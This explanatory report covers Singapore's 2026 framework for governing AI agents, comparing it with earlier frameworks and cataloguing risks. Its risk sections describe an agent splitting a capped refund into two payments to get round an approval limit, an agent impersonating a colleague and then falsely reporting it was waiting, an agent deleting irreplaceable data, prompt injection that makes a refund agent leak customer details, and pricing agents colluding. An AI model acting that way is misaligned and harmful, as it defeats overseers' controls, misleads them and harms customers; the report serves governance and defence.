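# Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (January 2026)

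## What Singapore published and how an AI agent works

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is voluntary guidance from the government of Singapore for organisations that use AI agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published Version 1.0 on 22 January 2026. It published Version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. An AI agent uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to plan and take actions over several steps to reach a goal set by a user. For example, an agent can look up a customer's order and refund the money, rather than just explain how to claim a refund as a chatbot would.

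On the page announcing the revision, IMDA describes its work as both building up Singapore's digital economy and media sector and administering licences and codes of practice (*Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The agentic framework is neither a licence condition nor a code of practice.

### The launch

Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced Version 1.0 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In a speech to business leaders there the same day, she presented it as the next step after Singapore's 2019 and 2024 frameworks and said that guardrails should "embolden our ambitions" (Teo, 2026, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at EDB-Temasek Business Leaders Gathering Lunch*).

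She told reporters that the text was "still not as fully fleshed out as we would like it to be", according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). She argued for publishing it anyway because organisations were still designing their agent systems, so even incomplete expectations could shape those designs. She also wanted foreign suppliers to know what to abide by when serving clients in Singapore, and smaller companies to have know-how that larger ones already had.

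Teo's ministry, MDDI, says in its launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that the framework is for organisations looking to deploy agents, whether they develop them in-house or use someone else's. A shop that rents a ready-made customer-service agent is therefore as much a deployer as a bank that writes its own. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a legal commentary, states that the risk areas would be particularly relevant to financial institutions, healthcare providers and their suppliers, because they may handle more sensitive data.

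Members of Parliament have asked more than once whether the guidance will stay voluntary. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim asked what would turn it "from a voluntary code to enforceable standards" in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied in writing that the framework "sets out guidance", which the ministry would adjust as it watched how different sectors used agents, but did not say what would trigger the change to enforceable standards. Asked in August about mandatory rules for high-consequence deployments, MDDI again described the framework as guidance and referred the questioner to an earlier reply on high-risk AI.

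Elysia Tan (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its existing frameworks to account for agents' greater autonomy. A week later, IMDA released a companion starter kit for testing agents. The kit checks both whether an agent reached the right outcome and how it got there, according to Chee (2026) in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*.

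### The parts of an agent

IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, so it works from common features. Agents can plan, make decisions and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a user's goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the competing criteria, shows how widely the definitions differ. One scale ranks systems by how much they can automate, from a single task up to every task without oversight. Another ranks them by the role the AI plays, and uses "consultant" for an AI that helps only when a human calls on it. A third uses the same word in almost the opposite way, with the human as the consultant and the agent taking the initiative over long stretches of work.

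IMDA's framework focuses on agents that run on generative AI models. It mostly leaves out software agents that follow fixed rules, which are much older.

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to handle complaints, and a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants a refund. The agent first uses its model, instructions and memory, all of which a simple chatbot also has. The model is the language model at the centre of the agent, which takes in and produces text. The instructions, which the retailer writes in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits, for example that it may refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery. Memory is stored information that the model can use, such as the customer's earlier messages. When the complaint arrives, the surrounding software gives the model the instructions, the relevant memory and the new message together.

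The model then plans a series of steps: find the order, compare the delivery date with the refund rule, pay the refund, and write to the customer. Nobody programmed that sequence for this complaint, and the model would have planned different steps if the customer had reported a missing parcel.

To carry out the plan, the agent needs tools, which are functions it can call to act on other systems. The model typically outputs a short structured request that names the order-lookup tool and gives the customer's email address. Ordinary software, not the model, then searches the order database and returns the result to the model as text. The result shows that the customer bought one kettle for S$60 and received it four days ago. The model then calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, and this call moves money. Once the payment system confirms the refund, the model writes the reply.

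Protocols are the shared formats for these exchanges. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. The retailer can use it to link its agent to the order system and the payment provider without inventing a new format for each. The Agent2Agent Protocol similarly connects agents to each other. Version 1.5 also mentions newer protocols from OpenAI, Alipay and Google for buying and selling.

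Version 1.0 lists only those six parts. Version 1.5 adds two more for safety. Controls include limits on what the agent may see or change, automatic checks on its behaviour, and requirements for human approval. Logging and monitoring record what the agent did, so that someone can later reconstruct why the kettle's owner received S$60. The additions are sensible because nothing in the first six parts catches mistakes. If the lookup returns another customer's order, the refund tool will refund that order.

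### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents with the same eight parts can differ enormously in what they are able to do. IMDA separates two measures of this.

An agent's action-space is the range of actions it is permitted to take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for using them. One factor is which systems the agent can reach. It may be limited to a sandbox (an environment sealed off from other systems), or it may have access to the organisation's internal systems, or to external ones as well. The other factor is whether it can only read data or also write (change) it. The retailer's agent has a small action-space if it can only look up orders. The refund tool enlarges it, and a link to the courier's booking system would enlarge it further. A computer-use agent, which operates a computer or browser through the screen as a person would, has among the largest action-spaces. It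 can do most of what an employee at the same machine could, without anyone having defined a tool for each action.

Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act. It depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely humans are involved. An agent that must follow a detailed standard procedure has fewer decisions to make than one told to use its judgment. According to IMDA, most business deployments mix fixed rules with some autonomy.

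An agent's action-space and autonomy can vary independently. IMDA illustrates this with a software-engineering agent. With little of either, the agent can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open any of them. With more autonomy but a similarly small action-space, it can search and read every file to diagnose a fault but can't change anything. With a large action-space but little autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. With a large action-space and high autonomy, it can write code, test it and release it to users on its own.

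IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that determine how bad a failure would be, and the agent's autonomy among those that determine how likely one is. In the retailer's case, a S$100 ceiling built into the refund tool limits the loss on any single refund, however badly the model reasons. A stricter written procedure should make wrong refunds rarer, but it doesn't limit how large they can be.

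Reducing an agent's autonomy also makes it less useful. Teo (2026) observed in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, a speech given the month after the launch, that autonomy both makes agents helpful and introduces new risk. If a retailer's staff have to approve every step of every refund, the agent saves little work.

### Four levels of human involvement

The framework describes four levels of human involvement. The four versions of the refund agent below differ only in autonomy, since they all have the same tools and therefore the same action-space.

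| Level | What the human does | The refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | An employee approves the order lookup, then the refund, then the reply |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | The agent finds the order alone but waits for approval before any payment; the employee can step in and finish the case |
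| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in at failures | The agent pays refunds up to a set amount, say S$100, and asks an employee about anything larger |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the task, but may audit it afterwards | The agent pays every refund, and an employee later checks a sample of the logs |

The payment rows follow IMDA's examples, which require approval before any payment at the second level and only before payments above a predefined amount at the third. The step between those two levels is probably the largest in practice, because employees go from seeing every refund to not knowing about most of them.

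IMDA cites the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) as a reference for its own levels. That scale has five levels, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so a developer can give a very capable agent little of it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, keeps all five levels and traces such scales back to a ten-level one for the remote control of undersea machines.

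IMDA leaves out the consultant level, where the agent leads the work but asks the user for expertise and preferences. The refund agent, for example, might ask an employee whether a loyal customer would prefer a replacement kettle, which is asking for advice rather than permission. Such an agent has no obvious place among IMDA's four levels, and IMDA does not explain the omission. This seems minor for refunds, where the agent mainly needs permission, but it would matter more for an agent that drafts contracts or plans projects.

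At the lowest level, the human "directs and approves" every step in Version 1.0, but reviews and approves every action in Version 1.5. The newer wording fits the level's name better, since an agent that proposes steps is already doing some of the directing.

This does not mean that every task should get the lowest level. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale. Approval can also become a habit. An employee who has approved 400 correct refunds may not read the next one closely. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question for the approver level.

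### Several agents at once

Organisations often split a job among several agents. Version 1.0 gave performance as the reason, since agents can specialise and work in parallel. Version 1.5 adds that the deployer can set each agent's tools and permissions separately, a reason that has more to do with safety. The agent that reads customers' messages, and so is exposed to whatever strangers write, need not be able to pay out money.

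The framework describes three simple patterns for combining agents. In a sequential system, each agent takes the previous one's output as its input. For example, one agent sorts the complaint, a second checks the order against the refund rule, and a third pays the refund. In a supervisor system, one agent coordinates specialised agents, calling them as if they were tools. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand over to one another as needed. One might trace the parcel while another examines the customer's photograph of the kettle.

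IMDA suggests that a well-defined task with clear steps can suit a sequence and that an open-ended task may benefit from a swarm, but it does not rank the patterns. Most refunds would therefore suit a sequence. Adding agents also creates more ways for their actions to conflict. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold.

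### The four dimensions

The framework's recommendations to deployers come under four headings, which IMDA calls dimensions:

1. Assess and bound the risks upfront: the deployer decides whether a task suits an agent at all, and limits the agent's tools, data and autonomy at the planning stage.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable: the deployer settles who is responsible for what, inside the organisation and among its suppliers, and sets checkpoints where a person must approve before the agent continues.
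3. Implement technical controls and processes: the deployer builds safeguards into the agent, tests it before launch, releases it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
4. Enable end-user responsibility: the deployer tells users what the agent can do and what data it can reach, and trains the employees who work with it.

IMDA intends deployers to work through the dimensions more than once. If monitoring shows the refund agent paying unusual amounts, the retailer should return to the first dimension and perhaps lower the limit on refunds.

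Version 1.0 invited organisations to submit case studies of how they had applied its advice. Version 1.5 draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and includes some of these case studies, each under the dimension it illustrates. The deployments in the following sections, from Dayos's IT helpdesk to Tencent's coding assistants, come from Version 1.5.

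## What the 2026 framework adds to Singapore's earlier ones

Singapore published two model frameworks before the agentic one. The first (2019, revised in 2020) concerns AI that predicts, classifies or recommends, such as a model that scores loan applications. The second (2024) concerns generative AI, which produces text, images and other media. MDDI names the 2020 framework as the foundation of the agentic one, even though AI agents run on generative models. The agentic framework is closer to the 2020 one because both give a single organisation practical advice about the AI it deploys, while much of the 2024 framework is about what governments, model developers and researchers should do together.

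### The 2020 framework

The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), a role that IMDA itself holds by law, published the first edition in Davos on 23 January 2019. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), followed a year later. It starts from two principles: decisions that involve AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should protect people's interests, including their safety. The advice falls into four areas:

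1. Internal governance structures and measures: who in the organisation answers for each stage of an AI system, and how the organisation manages the risks.
2. Level of human involvement: how much of a decision the organisation leaves to the AI.
3. Operations management: how the organisation prepares data and how it selects, tests and maintains models.
4. Stakeholder interaction and communication: what the organisation tells customers and others, and how they can question a decision.

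For the second area, PDPC distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends, as when it suggests diagnoses but a doctor makes the final decision. With a human over the loop, a person supervises and can take control, as when a driver changes a satnav's route. With a human out of the loop, the AI decides and nobody can override it.

An organisation chooses a level by estimating the severity and probability of harm from a wrong decision, then placing the decision in a two-by-two matrix. PDPC's worked example is an online shop that recommends food products. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so PDPC suggests leaving the human out of the loop, whether bad recommendations are common or rare. PDPC's simplified guide, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), instead puts the levels on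 a single scale from low to high harm.

The second edition clarified that other factors can matter, including whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could feasibly be involved. Grab, a ride-hailing company, left humans out of the loop because it made more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, far too many for people to review, and a poor match rarely endangered anyone. DBS Bank considered the same matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and put a human over the loop, according to Computer Weekly.

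PDPC's 2020 framework left out two subjects that matter a great deal for agents: catastrophic failure caused by a cyberattack on an organisation that depends on AI, and off-the-shelf software that has gained AI features. It therefore did not cover a shop that switched on a new AI feature in its existing customer-service software, but the agentic framework explicitly covers third-party agents.

### The 2024 framework

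The final version of the generative AI framework dates from 30 May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, a law firm's summary. IMDA produced it with the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore set up to develop AI testing tools with open-source contributors. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has nine dimensions:

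1. Accountability: dividing responsibility among model developers, cloud providers and deployers according to how much each controls.
2. Data: the quality of training data, and clear rules on using personal and copyrighted material.
3. Trusted development and deployment: basic safety practices, and disclosure modelled on food labels.
4. Incident reporting: channels for reporting flaws and failures, including to authorities where the law requires it.
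5. Testing and assurance: tests by independent third parties, to common standards.
6. Security: protection against new kinds of attack on the models themselves.
7. Content provenance: watermarks and other ways to tell where content came from.
8. Safety and alignment research: work on making models follow human intentions and values.
9. AI for public good: wider access, better public services, worker training and sustainability.

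The 2020 practices became part of the third dimension. Several other dimensions contain proposals that no deployer could carry out alone, such as studying no-fault insurance for harm that no company is responsible for.

The 2024 Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI hardly mentions agents. Under safety research, the AI Verify Foundation listed "long horizon planning" and autonomous replication as potentially dangerous abilities that tests should detect early. Less than two years later, IMDA listed planning among the ordinary parts of an agent. In this respect, the 2026 framework responds to a change in what companies were already buying and building.

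### What carries over and what is new

IMDA does not publish a mapping between its frameworks. The table below pairs each dimension of the agentic framework with the nearest earlier advice.

| Agentic framework | Nearest advice in 2020 | Nearest advice in 2024 | New for agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess and bound the risks upfront | Probability and severity of harm; risk management | Trusted development and deployment; security | Limits on tools; an identity for each agent |
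| Make humans meaningfully accountable | Internal governance; level of human involvement | Accountability | Approval at set points within a task, such as before irreversible actions |
| Implement technical controls and processes | Operations management | Trusted development and deployment; testing; security; incident reporting | Controls on plans, tools and protocols; tests of whole workflows |
| Enable end-user responsibility | Communication with customers; staff training | Worker training, under AI for public good | Protection against the loss of staff skills |

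The 2026 framework keeps the basic position of the earlier ones almost unchanged. Organisations remain responsible for what their AI does, should give named people or teams clear roles, and should tell customers when they are dealing with AI. The advice to monitor AI after launch also carries over, and PDPC suggested automated monitoring in 2020 to extend human oversight.

Limits on tools are new because older systems mostly had no tools. A model that scores loan applications, for example, outputs a number, and a person or a conventional program acts on it. An agent can act on its own output, so IMDA recommends least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the tools and data its task needs. The online retailer's refund agent needs the order database and the refund tool, but not the staff payroll.

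The earlier frameworks did not cover agent identity either. IMDA advises giving each agent its own identity, tying it to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording whether it acts independently or on a user's behalf. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a shop assistant may refund at most S$50, an agent working for that assistant should have the same limit. IMDA admits that current identity systems handle agents poorly, since they are typically designed for one individual with fixed permissions. An agent may serve several people with different permissions, or create further agents to do part of its work.

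The 2026 framework reworks the 2020 levels of human involvement. Under PDPC's 2020 method, an organisation picks one level for each type of decision. IMDA instead advises deployers to set checkpoints within a task, so that the same agent can look up orders freely but stops for approval before it deletes a record. Reversibility, a supplementary consideration in 2020, is now a main risk factor and a reason to set a checkpoint.

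Testing has changed in a similar way. In 2020, testing usually focused on how accurate a model was, how it handled faulty input, and whether it gave the same result in the same situation. For agents, IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow, including the agent's reasoning and whether it called the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. Testing only the final output could miss a serious fault, such as the refund agent opening three other customers' records before paying the correct S$60.

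In the 2026 framework, IMDA adds the concern that staff may forget how to do the work themselves. Earlier guidance focused on skills that staff needed to gain. PDPC wanted them to learn enough about AI to interpret its output and notice bias, and in 2024 the emphasis was on retraining workers for changing jobs. Agents also take over the entry-level tasks from which new employees have usually learned the job. IMDA recommends that organisations identify the core skills of each job and make sure that people still practise them.

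The agentic framework omits some older advice, so it supplements the earlier frameworks rather than replacing them. IMDA warns about biased actions, for instance in hiring, but does not include fairness among the things to test in an agent. PDPC's 2020 framework describes a fairness test, which is to change a sensitive attribute such as race or gender and check that the decision stays the same. It also discusses when to let customers opt out of AI, which IMDA does not discuss for agents. IMDA tells deployers to log failures and escalate them to a human supervisor, but does not repeat the 2024 framework's advice on notifying authorities and the public about serious incidents.

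### One refund under both methods

In the previous section's example, a customer wants S$60 back from a retailer for a cracked kettle. Under the 2020 method, the retailer considers the harm from a wrong decision. A wrong refusal would cost the customer S$60, and a wrong approval would cost the retailer the same. The severity is low, as with the food recommendations, so the retailer could leave humans out of the loop. If a refusal could matter to customers, PDPC would also have the retailer offer human review.

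IMDA's method also starts from likelihood and impact, but its factors describe the agent as well as the decision. The refund agent can read personal data and move money through an outside payment system. It also reads messages from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, where text in an agent's input makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. Someone might write a complaint that tricks the agent into refunding undamaged goods.

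The possible loss then depends on what the refund tool allows rather than the price of one kettle. A thousand false refunds of S$60 come to S$60,000. The 2020 matrix could capture this if the retailer thought to assess all the refunds together, but nothing in PDPC's examples would prompt it to. IMDA's factors point directly to this risk because they include the agent's access to external systems and the scope of its actions.

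PDPC's method therefore points to automatic approval, whereas IMDA's points first to changing the design, for example by capping each refund and the day's total. IMDA's method then points to a checkpoint, because IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that may need human approval.

The gap narrows once the ceilings are in place. At the third of IMDA's four levels of human involvement, the kettle refund could still go through automatically. IMDA offers no formula for combining its risk factors, so the retailer has to judge how large a refund must be to need an employee's approval, and two careful retailers could reach different answers.

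Under the 2020 method, the reply to the customer, a polite email about a kettle, is among the least harmful AI outputs. The 2026 framework, however, lists sending communications among its irreversible actions. Read literally, the list would require an employee to approve every reply. But IMDA presents it as examples rather than rules, and most retailers would presumably exempt routine messages.

### The two agency documents behind Version 1.0

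Two government agencies had already written more technical guidance on agents. GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, wrote the *Agentic Risk and Capability Framework*, and the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) wrote a *Draft Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* for public consultation. IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent's parts from these two documents and a guide by the AI company Anthropic. IMDA also lists a short sample of controls and refers deployers to both agencies for a fuller list.

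IMDA's account of where risks come from follows the CSA draft. Agents inherit the flaws of both ordinary software and language models, so most of the dangers are familiar ones in new forms.

IMDA also points to the CSA draft for two security methods. Threat modelling means working out in advance the specific steps an attacker might take. Taint tracing means mapping every workflow and following untrusted data through it. In the refund system, the retailer would mark the customer's message as untrusted and trace it from the complaint form into the agent's memory and on to the refund tool. If the message can influence a payment without passing any check, the retailer needs to add one along that path.

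Version 1.5 still cites the addendum as a draft. CSA and the research organisation FAR.AI also wrote a discussion paper, *Securing Agentic AI*. The paper came out a few months before Version 1.0, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, and IMDA cites it for a longer list of the parties involved in supplying an agent.

### What changed in Version 1.5

The framework grew from 27 pages to 53 in four months. Case studies account for much of the growth, but feedback from companies also changed the advice.

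Version 1.0 dealt with risks between agents in two short examples. Version 1.5 has a separate section on them. It covers agents that misunderstand one another, work against each other or appear to collude, and organisations that lose track of how many agents they have. IMDA adds that researchers are still studying the extent to which these risks differ in kind from those of a single agent.

The list of risk factors grew from eight to ten. One new factor is the complexity of the whole system, because several agents that hand work to each other are harder to predict than one that follows a fixed sequence. The other is whether an outside company provides or operates the agent, which can limit what the deployer sees and controls. The 2020 framework had partly excluded software bought from vendors. IMDA also made two existing factors more specific. Access to sensitive data is riskier when an agent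 has stored memory, because it can keep that data from one session to the next, and an action is harder to reverse if it creates an obligation such as a contract.

Version 1.5 also separates two groups in IMDA's diagram of the supply chain: companies that provide a platform for building agents, and the system providers and app developers who make the agents. Version 1.0 put providers of platforms and finished products in a single category. The retailer might rent a refund agent from a small software firm that built it on a large company's platform. If the agent goes wrong, the retailer needs to know which of the two can change its permissions and which holds its logs.

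Probably the most important change is that version 1.5 tells deployers to prefer structural controls, which the surrounding software or hardware enforces, over prompt-layer controls, which are written instructions that the agent may fail to follow. Version 1.0 recommended least privilege but did not rank kinds of control. The retailer's S$100 ceiling, built into the refund tool, is a structural control. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, which a model may judge better. Its sample controls for planning also still rely on prompts, such as asking the agent to reflect on whether its plan follows the user's instructions.

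The 2026 framework adds guidance on change management. Small modifications can have large effects in a system with many connected parts, so IMDA advises deployers to define in advance which events should start a review, such as a new model version, a changed tool, a drop in performance or a new legal requirement. The depth of the review depends on the risk. Refining a prompt may need only a light check, while a model update or a change in autonomy may need a full one. These cases could be hard to tell apart. If the retailer replaces "follow the refund procedure" with "use your judgment", it edits one line of a prompt but greatly widens what the agent decides.

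Smaller additions make earlier advice more concrete. Version 1.0 told organisations to audit human oversight regularly but didn't say how. Version 1.5 suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It also treats the loss of staff skills as a business continuity risk, since a company may need people to take over when an agent fails.

IMDA illustrates the framework with 14 case studies from companies and public bodies and its own worked example on the open-source agent platform OpenClaw, much as PDPC added industry examples to the first edition's advice in 2020. Version 1.0 invited examples of how organisations set alert thresholds and process large volumes of agent logs, but none of the published cases explains either in detail.

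## The risks the framework identifies

IMDA regards the risks of agents as familiar. An agent inherits weaknesses from ordinary software, such as SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form meant for text. It also inherits hallucination (stating invented facts), bias, data leakage and prompt injection from language models. These faults show up differently in agents. A shop's chatbot that invents a refund rule gives a customer false information, while a refund agent may pay out money under the rule it invented.

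### How a fault enters

IMDA traces faults to three parts that a simple chatbot lacks: planning, tools and protocols.

A faulty plan may be impossible to carry out, contradict what the user meant, or drift from an earlier plan. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' errors, reconstructs an agent's attempt to change a flight booking. At step 25 the agent committed to an upgrade that the booking system's rules made impossible. Two steps later the system charged $725 for both flights in business class, more than the customer's gift card held. The agent mistook this for a payment problem, switched to another gift card and kept retrying. It handed the case to a human at step 45.

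An agent can call a tool that doesn't exist, call the wrong tool, or call the right one with the wrong input. For example, if the online retailer's refund tool takes amounts in cents and the model enters 60 for the S$60 kettle, the tool will accept 60 as a valid amount and refund the customer 60 cents.

IMDA's example of a protocol risk is an untrusted MCP server that contains code to steal the user's data. The retailer might install a free parcel-tracking server that answers every request correctly but also sends each customer's address to its developer, so the data would leak even though the model made no mistake.

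### The five harmful outcomes

IMDA groups the resulting harm into five outcomes:

- Erroneous actions: the agent does its job wrongly, for example by booking a medical appointment on the wrong date or writing code with a security flaw.
- Unauthorised actions: the agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval that company policy requires.
- Biased or unfair actions: the agent treats groups of people unfairly, for example in hiring, awarding grants or choosing suppliers.
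- Data breaches: the agent exposes or wrongly changes sensitive data, because an attacker exploits it or because it fails to recognise the data as sensitive.
- Disruption to connected systems: the agent damages or overloads other systems, for example by deleting the code of a live service or flooding it with requests.

One event can involve several of the framework's risks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. This was an error, a loss of data and probably an unauthorised action, yet the run still passed the benchmark's final check.

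An agent can also take unauthorised actions without an attacker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

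### An unauthorised payment and a data leak

Suppose the retailer requires an employee's approval for refunds above S$100, and its refund tool rejects any single payment above that amount. A customer claims S$180 for a broken coffee machine. The agent, instructed to resolve complaints quickly, tries to pay S$180 and gets an error. It then plans a way around the error and pays S$90 twice. The tool accepts both payments, no employee sees the case, and if the claim was false, the retailer has probably lost the money.

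The retailer's ceiling worked as built, but it limited each payment instead of the whole refund, which the policy covered. A limit per order would have stopped the second payment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report that IMDA cites, gives an invented example of the same trick. In it, a purchasing agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999 because anything above $10,000 needs the finance chief's approval.

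IMDA lists speed and volume as a risk because an agent could repeat an action hundreds of times before anyone read the logs. It also warns that making people watch agents constantly leads to fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable.

A stranger could obtain another customer's personal data by sending the retailer a complaint that includes a request to look up the order under that customer's email address and quote the delivery details "for verification". The model receives this request as text alongside the retailer's instructions, and may follow it. If it does, it calls the order-lookup tool, which accepts any email address and returns a name, a home address and a list of purchases. The model copies these into its reply, which the retailer can't take back once the email tool has sent it.

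This attack needs untrusted text, access to private data and a way to send data out. The retailer can prevent it by making the lookup tool return only the orders of the customer who wrote in. Data can also leak without an attacker. IMDA warns that agents working together often share memory and intermediate results, so one customer's address could end up in a reply to another customer.

### How errors compound

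IMDA's example of a compounding error is a hallucinated inventory figure that later steps treat as fact, so they order far too much or too little stock. Reid and colleagues give a longer hypothetical example, in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". Three other agents then act on the wrong figure without misreading anything themselves: one orders materials for 105,000 units, the next reschedules the factory, and the last books trucks and warehouses.

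Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, the agent completes the task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). With 100 steps, it does so about 37% of the time. To complete the 20-step task 99% of the time, it could fail at no more than about one step in 2,000.

Real agents don't fit either assumption, because they can recover from a mistake and their steps are far from independent. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs across software engineering, computer use and science. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. At that rate of recovery, the 20-step task would succeed about 87% of the time. But a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

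The effect of this dependence on the 82% is less clear. In an extreme case, one run in 100 fails at every step and the other 99 are perfect. Each step and the whole task then succeed 99% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows more generally that multiplying the step rates understates reliability when successes tend to occur together. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) instead reports that reliability fell faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to correlated errors. Correlation alone can't explain that if the average success rate per step stays the same. A likelier explanation is that agents make more errors per step as a task goes on. The 82% therefore illustrates why long tasks are fragile, but it doesn't reliably predict how any particular agent will perform.

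Agents often have the information they need to catch an error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample excludes successful ones, so the study can't show how often agents catch their errors. Still, the findings suggest that a separate check, such as comparing the inventory figure with last month's, could prevent many failures.

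### Risks from several agents

For the multi-agent risks that Version 1.5 added, IMDA cites Reid and colleagues.

Agent sprawl occurs when an organisation creates agents faster than it can track them. The retailer's marketing team might build one for a Christmas campaign and forget about it in January, leaving it with access to the customer database. Old agents may also communicate badly with newer ones.

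Miscoordination occurs when agents interpret the same thing differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one agent reports that a damaged electrical substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes another blackout.

Agents with different goals can also conflict, like the refund and revenue-protection agents mentioned earlier. If one promises S$150 and the other blocks the payment, the customer complains again and may get the same promise, even though both agents are doing what the retailer asked. Similarly, the purchasing agent that split its orders had the goal of keeping products in stock, while the approval rule came from another agent that was meant to reduce the cash tied up in inventory.

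Finally, IMDA warns of emergent behaviour, which tests of each agent alone cannot predict. If ten agents can each respond in four ways, there are more than a million combinations. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using the same tools and computing budgets. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70% worse on a planning task. Agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. These figures count errors in the agents' working, not failed tasks. The range in team performance is a strong reason for deployers to test the whole team on the actual task.

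### Whether pricing agents collude

Collusion is the most researched multi-agent risk. IMDA is concerned that pricing agents at different companies could observe one another's prices and settle on high ones without being told to.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this in a simulated market with two sellers. In each of 300 rounds, each seller's language model set a price after receiving both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. The models could not message each other and were instructed to maximise long-run profit. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, and were higher when the instructions repeated the profit goal than when they mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells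 more.

The original experiments used GPT-4. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues reran the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that repeated the profit goal. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. To test a possible cause, they also inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into GPT-4 agents' notes, and the agents then charged substantially more.

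The effect depends heavily on which agents are competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. Its "patient" agents aim for long-term profit, while its "short-sighted" agents aim for immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
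| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The information a deployer gives its agents can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they received the full history of their rivals' prices, but moved towards competitive prices when they received only summaries of their own results. In the same study, conventional pricing algorithms ended near the competitive price in 25 of 28 simulated markets. Individual runs with language models varied widely, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

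Replacing an agent that colludes on prices may not help customers. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna in which agents colluded in three of five markets, while prices in the other two stayed above even the monopoly level. Replacing one of the colluding agents mostly ended the collusion, but only because the new agent charged more.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, notes that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market. It also concludes that reading an agent's written reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. The retailer could test its pricing agent thoroughly in isolation and find nothing wrong, because the problem appears only when a rival's agent responds.

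### Evidence and omissions

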